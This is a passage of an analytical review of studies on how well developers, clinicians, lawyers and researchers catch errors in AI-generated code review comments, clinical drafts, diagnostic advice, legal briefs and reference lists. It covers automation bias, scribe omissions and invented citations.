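| Correct comments | 80 | 50 |
| Incorrect comments | 20 | 50 |
| Correct comments acted on | 64 (80%) | 25 (50%) |
| Incorrect comments acted on | 16 (80%) | 25 (50%) |

The more accurate tool has the higher precision, so the ranking is perfect. But within each tool, developers act on wrong comments exactly as often as on right ones, so their discrimination is zero. Developers who sorted every comment perfectly would rank the two tools the same way, so the ranking can't show whether developers can tell right comments from wrong ones. Statisticians call inferring individual behaviour from group averages the ecological fallacy.

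The overall averages also don't show whether developers can tell good comments from bad ones. Under the benchmark's usual filters, developers acted on about 60% of comments, close to the 61% that experts found to be real. But developers who chose comments at random could also act on 60% of them, and about 39% of the comments they acted on would be wrong.

The correlation has two further weaknesses. Each tool contributed only 6 to 32 rated comments, so a few ratings could move a tool several places. The two scores are also not fully independent. The experts did not see the language model's decisions, but they did see the finished code, including edits made after the comment. 55 of the 91 comments that counted as real did so because the expert saw that a later edit had fixed the problem. Such an edit also earns a comment credit for precision, so some agreement between the scores is built in.

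A better test would compare the expert's verdict on each of the 150 comments with the developer's response to it. That would give a catch rate and a false-alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues have released their ratings for each comment, which should make this comparison possible, although the experts would first need to judge the code as it stood when the tool commented.

Developers may often not sort an AI tool's review comments at all. The benchmark's records include 518,000 merged pull requests that an AI tool had reviewed, and more than half show no human activity after the review. The developer may have read and rejected every comment, or may never have opened the page. The default rankings leave these cases out. That makes sense for comparing tools, but it also removes the people who merge without reading, who matter a good deal when judging how well human review works.

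### Starting from a ChatGPT review

The experiment by Tufano and colleagues comes closer to observing the decisions themselves. They planted 48 issues in 12 small programs, from duplicated code to logic errors, and avoided anything as obvious as a crash. Then 29 developers, with an average of 11 years of programming experience, wrote 72 reviews. A third of the reviews started from scratch, a third from a review by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4, and a third from a review that listed every planted issue and nothing else. The researchers had written this complete review themselves but told participants that an AI system had generated it. Participants could delete, reword or add comments.

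| | No AI review | ChatGPT review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the starting review (average) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Starting issues kept (average) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Planted issues in the final review | median 50% | median 50% | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

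Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported more issues in total than unaided reviewers, but the extra ones were minor. They found no more of the planted issues, which two outside developers had rated as the most severe. ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average. If developers had kept those and found half of the rest, as unaided reviewers did with the full set, they would have reached about 71%. Their median was 50%, so they added very little to what ChatGPT had found. This comparison is rough, since it mixes an average with medians, and the issues that ChatGPT missed may also have been harder for people. In one program, ChatGPT missed a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of base 16.

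The likely reason is that the AI review narrowed where people looked. Unaided reviewers commented on widely different lines, while those with an AI review mostly stayed with the lines it mentioned. They seem to have treated the ChatGPT review as a list of places to check, and once they had finished the list they felt about as confident as everyone else. Skitka's students similarly missed events that the monitoring aid had not announced. But Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which seeing earlier comments helped reviewers find certain kinds of bug that they would otherwise have overlooked.

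With only 24 reviews in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Judging by the published standard error, the ChatGPT review could have halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted issue. The differences in time were not statistically reliable either, though nothing suggests that the AI review saved time. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current tool would probably find more of the planted issues. The complete review shows the extreme case, in which people keep everything and still spend time checking it.

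The experiment is a weak test of sorting because nobody scored whether ChatGPT's comments were correct. Tufano and colleagues write that reviewers considered most of them valid. Keeping a comment does suggest that, but reviewers could have kept comments that were wrong. The table gives slight evidence that reviewers could tell good comments from bad, since they dropped about a fifth of ChatGPT's issues but almost none from the complete review, where every issue was genuine. They may have been removing bad comments, or trimming trivial ones from a longer list.

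### Why developers turn comments down

Larger studies from 2026 look at what developers say when they respond to an AI comment. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 54,713 comments that three AI tools posted in 341 Python projects. Developers resolved 72.9% of the comments from Copilot, 67.2% of those from Cursor and 54.8% of those from Codex. A comment is "resolved" when someone on the project clicks a button to close the discussion. People do this after fixing a problem, but they can also do it to dismiss a comment they have decided to ignore.

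The comparison between tools is also less informative because their resolved comments addressed different kinds of problems. Almost nine in ten of the resolved Codex and Cursor comments concerned functional defects, whereas a fifth of Copilot's concerned documentation, which is usually quicker to fix. The best predictor of whether developers resolved a comment was whether it came with a ready-made edit that they could apply on GitHub. Long and complicated comments were resolved less often. This suggests that developers are more likely to accept a comment that is easy to act on, regardless of whether it is right, although tools may offer ready-made edits mainly when the problem is simple and the answer clear.

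Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments in which a developer had replied, and sorted the replies by type.

| Developer's response | Discussions |
|---|---|
| Accepted the comment but left the discussion open | 114 |
| Kept the code because the design was intentional | 112 |
| Said that the suggestion was incorrect | 67 |
| Disagreed with the comment or questioned it | 39 |
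| Wanted more discussion | 36 |
| Passed the work to a colleague or an agent | 31 |
| Postponed the change | 25 |
| Accepted the problem as a trade-off | 19 |
| Said that the code already handled the problem | 12 |
| Dismissed the comment as low in value | 11 |
| Could not be classified | 4 |

About a quarter of these apparently rejected comments had in fact persuaded the developer. Developers replied that the tool had its facts wrong or had overlooked an existing fix in only 79 of the 470 cases (17%). In one, the tool warned that a change had removed some Java setup steps, and the developer answered that the steps had never existed. Many of the other comments may well have been correct. One developer agreed that a tool had found a problem in how the software reported access errors and promised to fix it in a later pull request. It would be a mistake to count this comment as wrong because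 it appeared to be rejected.

A developer who writes "false positive" is probably right more often than not, but the researchers recorded the replies without checking the code to see who was correct. Developers had replied to only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments, about 7%, and those who reply to a bot may have stronger reasons than others.

Experience seems to affect how developers respond to comments. The most active developers on a project defended the code as intentional in 29% of the sampled discussions, compared with 17% for less active ones, and accepted the comment in 19%, compared with 32%. Someone who remembers why the code looks the way it does can reject a plausible comment that a newcomer might apply. This fits Bainbridge's point that a monitor has to know how a process should run. But the two groups may have received different comments, and long-standing developers can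 be attached to bad decisions, so a higher rejection rate doesn't by itself show better sorting.

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 89% of developers who had encountered AI comments on code they were reviewing said they had checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. This is the share of developers who reported checking, not the share of comments they checked. About 35% said they encountered inaccurate comments at least half the time, and 54% said the comments missed important issues that often. Nearly half worried, at least half the time, that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarizes similar findings from industry. Across 4,335 pull requests, developers acted on many AI comments but also reported faulty, unnecessary and irrelevant ones, and the pull requests took longer to close on average.

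A developer who sorted an AI reviewer's comments perfectly could still end up with a weak review, because the AI may have missed important problems. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026) found in *From Code Review to Code Critique* that Meta's AI reviewer wrote too many comments about style and best practice, and too few about correctness, security and performance, compared with what human reviewers care about. Their replacement for it directs reviewers to the parts of a change that most need a look. Working through many minor comments also leaves a reviewer with less attention for bugs the AI didn't mention.

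The most harmful comments are probably those that are wrong but believable. One of Newman's interviewees described AI comments that make no sense on inspection, though "superficially it might make sense", and said that people change the code to follow them and introduce new problems. Neither the interviews nor the survey shows how common this is. In CodeReviewBench, such a comment would raise the tool's precision, because the developer acted on it.

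## Can clinicians find the errors in AI drafts and advice?

A 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* is probably the most direct test of sorting in medicine. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington edited AI replies to 18 messages from fictitious patients before "sending" them. Four of the replies contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one had a typo in a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one gave general advice about stomach viruses when a child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

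PCMed Project reports that the 20 physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the four faulty replies. Only one physician fixed all four. At least 13 missed each error, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. Two thirds of 20 is just over 13, so none of the errors can have been much easier to catch than the others. About as many physicians must have missed the typo as missed the possible blood clot.

Depending on the error, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent the faulty reply unedited, while at least 65% left the error in. So at least 20% edited the reply and still sent the error. Some physicians may hardly have read the drafts, but that can't explain all the uncorrected errors. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

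The result is based on only 80 chances to catch an error, and a different set of four errors could have produced a different catch rate. Neither summary reports how often physicians deleted good advice from the other 14 replies, so the catch rate can't be compared with a false-alarm rate. Physicians might do better with a patient they know than with an invented child, but worse when their inbox is full.

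### Most drafts go unused

Clinic staff left most AI drafts unused in three deployments covered by *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, using 12%, 17.5% and 20% of them. In the second deployment, they sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. A clinician's main defence against a bad draft is therefore often to discard it and write a new reply, which means judging the draft as a whole. Discarding the right drafts matters because, in an oncology experiment covered by the same review, about 7% of the AI replies to hypothetical patients posed a risk of severe harm or death.

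Chen and colleagues studied 1,570 drafts, of which clinicians at Stanford used 132. An automated checker found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded draft. The used drafts were less likely to leave the patient's question half answered, to contain another patient's data or to greet the patient by the wrong name. However, a few subtler faults, such as not telling a patient to seek urgent care, were slightly more common in the used drafts.

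Chen and colleagues had expected this pattern, in which clinicians screen out obvious flaws and let subtle ones through. The data support the claim about obvious flaws reasonably well, but not the one about subtle flaws. The largest increase for any subtle fault was 1.1 percentage points, and with 132 used drafts, one additional faulty draft raises a rate by about 0.8 points. The checker is also unreliable, since its exact labels matched a physician's for only half of the drafts in a test sample. And because it examined the drafts rather than the messages clinicians sent, it can't show how many of the 36 errors in the used drafts were corrected.

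### Notes about visits the doctor attended

AI scribes are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. The doctor who signs the note took part in the consultation, so they can check the draft against their memory as well as the chart.

Clinicians have plenty to check in AI-drafted notes. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, producing 565 notes. AI models proposed possible errors in the notes, and a panel of models then tried to refute each one. At least one error survived this check in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the three scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone calls. On one call, the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, and the note still described the patient's rash under physical examination.

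The 31.3% depends heavily on the standard of proof. In a sample of the notes, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97% as the researchers varied that standard. A physician on the research team judged some of the candidate errors without knowing the panel's verdicts. The physician accepted 20 of the 21 errors that the panel had confirmed, but also accepted all nine that it had rejected. The panel had rated those nine as important before rejecting them, so the strict count probably leaves out some real errors.

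*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) followed 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who used an AI scribe with real patients for two months. The physicians rated 356 of their own drafts. They reported omissions in 18%, invented information in 11.5%, and errors that could have caused serious harm in 5.3%. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which the doctor had never proposed. These rates include only the errors that the physicians noticed, because nobody else checked the drafts against a recording.

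The scribe's vendor also supplied editing data for 960 notes. Physicians left 14.9% of these notes untouched and changed a median of 9% of the words. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed. Much of this range probably reflects how particular each physician was about wording and detail, since the drafts are unlikely to have varied that much in accuracy. The untouched notes may have been correct, or the physicians may not have read them.

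Most edits seem to concern clinical facts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final versions for 200 real notes by 73 clinicians. Of 713 edited passages, 40% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms and 27% medication, while only 7% involved language and style. In one example, a draft gave the dose of an epilepsy drug as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed it to 500 mg. These clinicians were sorting good from bad within a draft during ordinary work, correcting one item and keeping the text around it. But Guo and colleagues sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, and they did not look for errors that remained.

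A study from Seoul, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), checked whether a known error in AI drafts remained in the final notes. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand, took an hour's break, and then edited AI drafts for the same cases. The researchers audited the drafts and found one invention, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced did not.

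That is much better than the result in Biro's experiment, but it concerns a single error, and the physicians had recently written up the same patient by hand. It also provides little evidence about false alarms. Three other physicians rated all the notes on a five-point scale without knowing how each had been written. They scored the edited notes slightly below the raw drafts for completeness (4.23 against 4.34) and correctness (4.38 against 4.45). The edited notes were more concise, so the physicians who edited them may have cut some good content along with unnecessary text. However, the differences in completeness and correctness were not reliable when the researchers counted only each rater's first look at a case.

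### Who removed the speech-recognition errors?

A frequently cited success for human review comes from older software that turns dictation into text. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, write that human review reduced clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures are the percentages of notes with at least one such error. They come from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, who compared 217 notes with the original recordings. Professional transcriptionists corrected each note before the physician reviewed it.

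| | Software's version | After the transcriptionist | After the physician signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 138 (63.6%) | 32 (14.7%) | 17 (7.8%) |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| All errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 |

The transcriptionists removed 427 clinically significant errors and the physicians removed 20, after allowing for any new ones they introduced. The physicians removed about half of the errors that reached them, which is respectable given that the easiest had presumably gone by then, but much lower than a reader would infer from 63.6% and 7.8% alone. An AI scribe's draft usually goes to the doctor without a transcriptionist checking it first.

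Zhou and colleagues also found that some physicians had barely read the notes they signed. When transcriptionists cannot make out a word, they leave question marks and blanks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes still contained these marks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. Another signed note described a "grown mass" where the physician had dictated "groin mass".

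### Are omissions harder to catch than inventions?

Most audits find that AI scribes leave things out more often than they make things up. Fox and colleagues cite audits in which omissions accounted for 54% to 86% of all errors, although omissions made up only 23.1% in their own count. According to them, differences in what auditors count as an error could alone produce a spread this wide, but the published audits do not show how much of it those differences explain. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* summarises a 2026 study by Grolleau and colleagues, who found omissions in 25 of 100 AI summaries and inventions in only 2. Omissions tend to be less serious than inventions. In one large set of annotated notes that O'Kane and colleagues describe, doctors classed 44% of the invented sentences as major, meaning that they could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment,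 compared with 16.7% of the omissions.

Omissions can be difficult to catch, as O'Kane and colleagues write, because they leave nothing on the page to check. The missing ibuprofen warning in the knee reply is an example. An invented detail, by contrast, can contradict what the doctor remembers. An emergency physician who never applied a splint has a reason to question the word "splint", and a doctor who held the consultation by telephone has a reason to question "examination".

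Another reason the omissions in Biro's experiment were harder to notice is that a draft could look complete despite them. The reply about stomach viruses answered the parent's question with a plausible explanation. To see that it lacked a warning about ketoacidosis, a physician had to diagnose the child from the parent's message and then compare that diagnosis with the draft.

Reviewers may also leave out the same things as the AI. Song and colleagues found six omissions in their AI drafts and checked whether the six physicians had included those items when writing by hand. The omitted item was also missing from 21 of 36 handwritten notes (58%). Song and colleagues conclude that the items were probably unimportant. They may be right, but a physician who forgets to record an important detail is also unlikely to notice that an AI draft lacks it. They do not report how often the physicians added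 the missing items while editing, so we can't tell whether the physicians caught omissions less often than the invented splint.

The direct evidence for this is weaker than the reasoning. In Biro's experiment, 15 of the 20 physicians missed the ketoacidosis and about 13 missed each of the other errors, including the typo. A difference of two physicians could easily be chance. Doctors also seem able to find omissions when somebody asks about them. Taylor and colleagues asked physicians in a survey whether the draft left out anything they would have included, and the physicians reported omissions more often than inventions. Their rate of 18% is close to the 15.4% of notes in which Fox and colleagues found an omission, though the scribes and consultations were different. Usually, nobody asks doctors about omissions when they sign a note at the end of a clinic.

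### When the AI system suggests the wrong diagnosis

Judging diagnostic advice is a different task. The physician reads a case, considers the AI system's recommendation and writes their own answer. A wrong recommendation does harm only if it changes the physician's mind or stops them from thinking further.

Qazi and colleagues tested this in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output critically. In the trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half had access to the original recommendations. The other half had access to a version in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. About 70% of both groups consulted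 the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice. They graded the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Participating physicians who received the original advice averaged 84.9%, and those who received the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

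Those averages understate the effect of flawed advice, because the second group received it on only half of its cases. If both groups did equally well on the other three cases, physicians in the second group put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. They therefore resisted the errors more often than not, but still did much worse than physicians with good advice.

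The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians do worse with partly wrong advice than with none. It also cannot show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. (A separate trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tests a nudge against the same problem.) A recommendation that lists diagnoses, reasons and next steps is a mixed output, and a physician could have kept the sound reasons while rejecting the conclusion. The scores combine all these parts, so they measure the quality of the final answer, not which parts of the advice the physician accepted.

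### Experience and wrong mammogram ratings

The best evidence on experience is older and involved no real AI system. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image was a suggested rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The accuracy figures in the table come from *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, and the last column applies the discrimination formula to them.

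| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when the suggestion was wrong | Discrimination (d'), at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 |

The inexperienced radiologists overrode 20.3% of the correct suggestions, since any rating that differed from a correct suggestion was wrong. They replaced 19.8% of the wrong suggestions with the right rating. There is no sign in these figures that they could tell right suggestions from wrong ones. The discrimination values are minimums because a radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion but chose another wrong rating is counted as having missed the error.

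The very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many of the wrong suggestions without overriding more of the right ones, so they were better at telling the two apart rather than more willing to disagree in general. Even so, they gave the wrong rating to more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

These percentages probably exaggerate the harm, because they compare cases with correct suggestions to cases with wrong ones, not to cases rated without any suggestion. Some of the errors would have happened anyway, and some of the 80% accuracy is due to the correct suggestions. The radiologists were also judging a single rating as a whole. Experience plausibly helps in the same way with a long draft, since an experienced doctor has a better idea of what should be in it. But the only support for that among the studies of AI drafts is the one junior physician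 in Seoul who left the splint in.

### Trials that found no harm

Access to AI advice does not always make physicians worse. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised 50 American physicians to diagnose up to six cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

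Nobody had inserted errors into the model's answers, so this trial shows how physicians respond to advice that is mostly good. Access to the model, which outscored them, raised their scores by only 2 points. They may have rejected correct suggestions, or they may never have asked the questions that would have produced them. In Qazi's trial, wrong advice lowered physicians' scores by 14 points. Together, the results give reason to doubt that doctors will keep good advice and reject bad advice. However, the trials used different cases and participants, so the two numbers do not measure how the same physicians respond to good and bad advice.

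*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, some of whom used a chatbot before they saw a specialist. To check whether doctors were copying the chatbot, the researchers tried to tell from the specialists' notes which patients had used it, and did little better than guessing. They also found no reliable difference in the recorded history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

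That conclusion goes too far. If the chatbot suggested what the doctors would have written anyway, the notes would look the same whether or not the doctors had copied from it. Rare errors would also be hard to detect this way, because a few wrong diagnoses among many ordinary notes would hardly change the overall pattern. The comparison is good evidence that the chatbot did not reshape the doctors' work as a whole, but it doesn't test what they would do with a wrong suggestion.

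### Real patients or known errors, but rarely both

The studies differ in three ways that limit how far their results carry over to a doctor signing a draft.

| Study | Setting | Errors | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Simulated inbox | Known in advance | Sorting within a draft |
| Chen and colleagues | Real inbox | Natural, counted by software | Using or discarding a draft |
| Taylor and colleagues | Real visits | Natural, reported by the physicians themselves | Finding errors in a draft |
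| Guo and colleagues | Real visits | Natural, not counted | Sorting within a draft |
| Song and colleagues | Past cases in a simulated record system | Natural, found by an audit | Sorting within a draft |
| Zhou and colleagues | Real dictation | Natural, found by comparison with recordings | Sorting within a draft |
| Qazi and colleagues | Written cases | Inserted | Diagnosis with optional advice |
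| Dratsch and colleagues | Mammograms with a fake AI system | Inserted | Whole-answer judgement |
| Goh and colleagues | Written cases | Natural, not counted | Diagnosis with optional advice |

Only Zhou and colleagues measured how many errors physicians removed from notes on their own patients, and they studied speech recognition in 2016. They could do this because they had the original recordings and made a fresh transcript of what each physician had said. Hospitals could repeat the study with AI scribes, which also start from a recording. They would have to compare the recording, the draft and the signed note for a sample of visits, then count the errors and omissions the doctor fixed and the correct statements the doctor removed.

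One obstacle is that the recordings are often deleted. O'Kane and colleagues note that guidance from NHS England, which runs the health service there, recommends automatic deletion where appropriate. This protects patients' privacy but removes the best record for checking a signed note. A hospital that wanted to know what share of errors its doctors catch would have to ask patients for permission to keep some recordings, at least until someone had compared them with the notes.

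## Can writers, lawyers and researchers remove false claims from AI text?

Much of the evidence on faulty AI prose concerns invented citations, because anyone can look up a court case or scientific paper years later and see whether it exists. By contrast, nobody can fully check the signed note from a hospital visit once the hospital deletes its recording. Prose can also contain errors that are harder to detect than invented citations.

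A legal brief can contain a false claim, such as a citation to a case that never existed. It can also mislead with true statements, such as an accurate description of an old ruling that leaves out that a higher court has overturned it. Or it can concede a point that the client might have won, and good lawyers may disagree about whether that was a mistake.

Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, lists ways to catch faults in AI-written briefs. A free lookup tool exposes invented cases. A citator, a database of how later courts treated each ruling, exposes overturned ones. Only "a lawyer who knows the client and the case" will spot a bad concession. Briefs also cite real cases for points that those cases don't make, and finding these false claims requires reading the rulings.

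### Invented cases in court

In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, now keeps a public database of such incidents. It held 2,334 in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people who represented themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. A separate British list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), has 100 confirmed, suspected or disputed incidents. Lawyers or law firms were responsible for 18% of them and people without a lawyer for 64%.

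An invented case can get past a judge as well. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Court of Appeals of Georgia, 2025), a woman had asked a trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before it went ahead. The husband's lawyer filed a response that cited two nonexistent cases. The trial court denied her request in an order that relied on the same two cases and that the lawyer appears to have drafted. The woman's side pointed out the fakes on appeal, but the lawyer ignored this and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. The appeals court threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. It suspected that an AI system had written the brief but made no finding about that.

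The opposing side caught the fakes, and it stood to gain from finding them. An opponent has a good reason to look up every case, whereas a judge who signs a draft order may assume that the lawyers already have. But an opponent can't stop a judge from issuing a faulty order. In October 2026, a federal appeals court vacated an injunction in Mississippi and gave the case to another judge. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the first judge's orders had cited fabricated parties, made-up quotations and a nonexistent case.

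### Deleting the citation but keeping the claim

Some lawyers fail to remove an error even after it is pointed out. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa (2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who learned that quotations in his brief did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false account of the cases, which were real. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally.

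Vaquill, a legal data company, summarises a 2025 Oregon case in which lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases had supported. The court called this a cover-up. In June 2026, Masnick reported on lawyers whose corrected brief contained more fake cases.

These lawyers had an easier job than most reviewers because they already knew where a fault was. The Delaware and Oregon lawyers corrected only the quotation or citation and kept the sentence that depended on it. If an AI system has invented a case to support a legal claim, the claim needs checking too, because it has no real support yet. A study that counted deleted citations would record both corrections as successes, even though the court still had a false statement of law before it.

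### Errors that nobody counts

These counts don't show how often lawyers catch invented cases, because nobody records the ones they delete before filing. Suppose lawyers filed 500 invented cases in a year. They would have caught half if their AI drafts had contained 1,000, and 99% if the drafts had contained 50,000.

The database also omits fakes that nobody noticed. Charlotin states in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it does not track all fake citations. An entry usually requires a court to have found or implied that someone relied on invented material. Leaving out the errors that lawyers remove in private makes lawyers look worse at catching fakes than they are, while leaving out the errors that courts overlook makes them look better.

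At least one of these hidden groups is probably large. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, in which AI tools built for legal research hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Those rates include wrong statements about real cases, and the tools have probably improved since. But Hicks cites an industry report that most legal professionals now use general-purpose AI tools at work. With that much use, 800 cases worldwide over more than three years is a small number, so either lawyers remove most of the invented cases or a great many remain unnoticed in court files.

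The trend is equally hard to interpret. The database lists 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin told Robert that he largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and that he doesn't think there are that many cases overall. He may well be right, but the decline could also be explained by more careful lawyers, or by a shift from invented cases to misdescribed ones, which courts are less likely to notice. Vaquill recorded 2,184 entries on 12 October, so the database grew by 150 in about six weeks. That is more than its total for the fourth quarter, which suggests that some of the additions were older cases and that the recent figures will rise.

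Asking people whether they check doesn't settle the question either. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) surveyed 380 law students in India. Students who had met fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at an average of 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for students who had never met one. The researchers suggest that students start checking after an invented case has misled them. But students who check more will also find more fabrications, which would produce the same pattern.

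### Invented references in scientific papers

The rate of invented references is easier to measure in scientific papers, because researchers can check every reference and not just the ones that caused trouble. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some real references also fail to match anything, because of formatting problems or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the excess over the rate of unmatched references before ChatGPT. By August 2025, the excess was between 0.2% and 0.4% of references in three of the four archives, and 1.9% in SSRN, which holds social science preprints. They estimate that papers added to the four archives in 2025 contained about 147,000 invented references.

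Few of the papers had reference lists that were mostly fake. Far more had a few fakes among real references, so these lists resemble the mixed outputs in medicine and code. In experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite, language models invented between 20% and 91% of the references they produced. The much lower rates in finished papers are weak evidence that authors remove nearly all the fakes, because most references in those papers never came from a language model.

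Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references with their published journal versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. Editors, reviewers and authors had removed about 15%, some perhaps only because an author cut a paragraph. The comparison leaves out papers that journals rejected, perhaps because of their references. Even so, 15% is low for an error that a title search can expose. The *BMJ*'s reviewers found roughly 30% of the major errors planted in test papers, and most of those errors would have taken far more thought to detect.

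The most likely explanation is that reviewers rarely look up references. Moderators at the preprint site arXiv don't systematically check them either, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references in submissions get past them. When nobody is responsible for checking, an error that is easy to verify can therefore survive as well as one that is hard to verify.

Conferences with several expert reviewers per paper have the same problem. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from three major language technology conferences and found at least one invented reference in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. These are minimum figures, because the researchers checked only references that mentioned certain venues and gave papers the benefit of the doubt. In 2025, 1.9% of main conference papers and 4.0% of papers at the attached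 workshops were affected. Stricter reviewing at the main conferences may explain some of that gap, but so may more careful authors.

At NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, the detection company GPTZero found 100 invented references in 53 accepted papers, about 1% of those it scanned. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that three to five people had reviewed each of those papers. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a much higher estimate, that about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and a security conference that year had at least two likely invented references. That estimate required two invented references per paper rather than one, so the five-fold difference must come mainly from how the checkers decided what was fake, or from the second conference.

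A quick check will not catch every made-up detail. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, describes a reference with a real title and the correct conference, but the listed authors were all wrong. Each was a prominent person in the field. Someone who searched for the title would have found a real paper and might have stopped there.

Experience also seems to help people catch invented references. On arXiv, papers with invented references had senior authors with 62% fewer earlier publications than those on similar papers without any, and the problem was rarer in larger teams. Someone who knows a field well may become suspicious when a reference credits a colleague with a paper they have never heard of. But junior researchers may also ask AI systems for references more often, which would give them more invented ones to catch.

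Unlike the court cases, invented references in biomedical papers show no sign of declining yet. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in *The Lancet* that found them in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Researchers probably wrote many of the newest papers in 2025, with older models. According to the *Lancet* study, AI may not account for all the invented references, since businesses that sell fake papers can make them up without it.

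### True facts and a wrong conclusion

Searching for a source's title won't reveal whether a summary of it is misleading. In the best-known relevant experiment, from 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. In one task, consultants had to advise a fictional company on which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet of figures and interview notes. The figures seemed complete, but a careful reading of the interviews revealed details that changed the answer. About 84% of consultants working without AI reached the right recommendation, compared with between 60% and 70% of those using GPT-4. Among the GPT-4 users, those who had received a short training on using the model did worse than those who had not.

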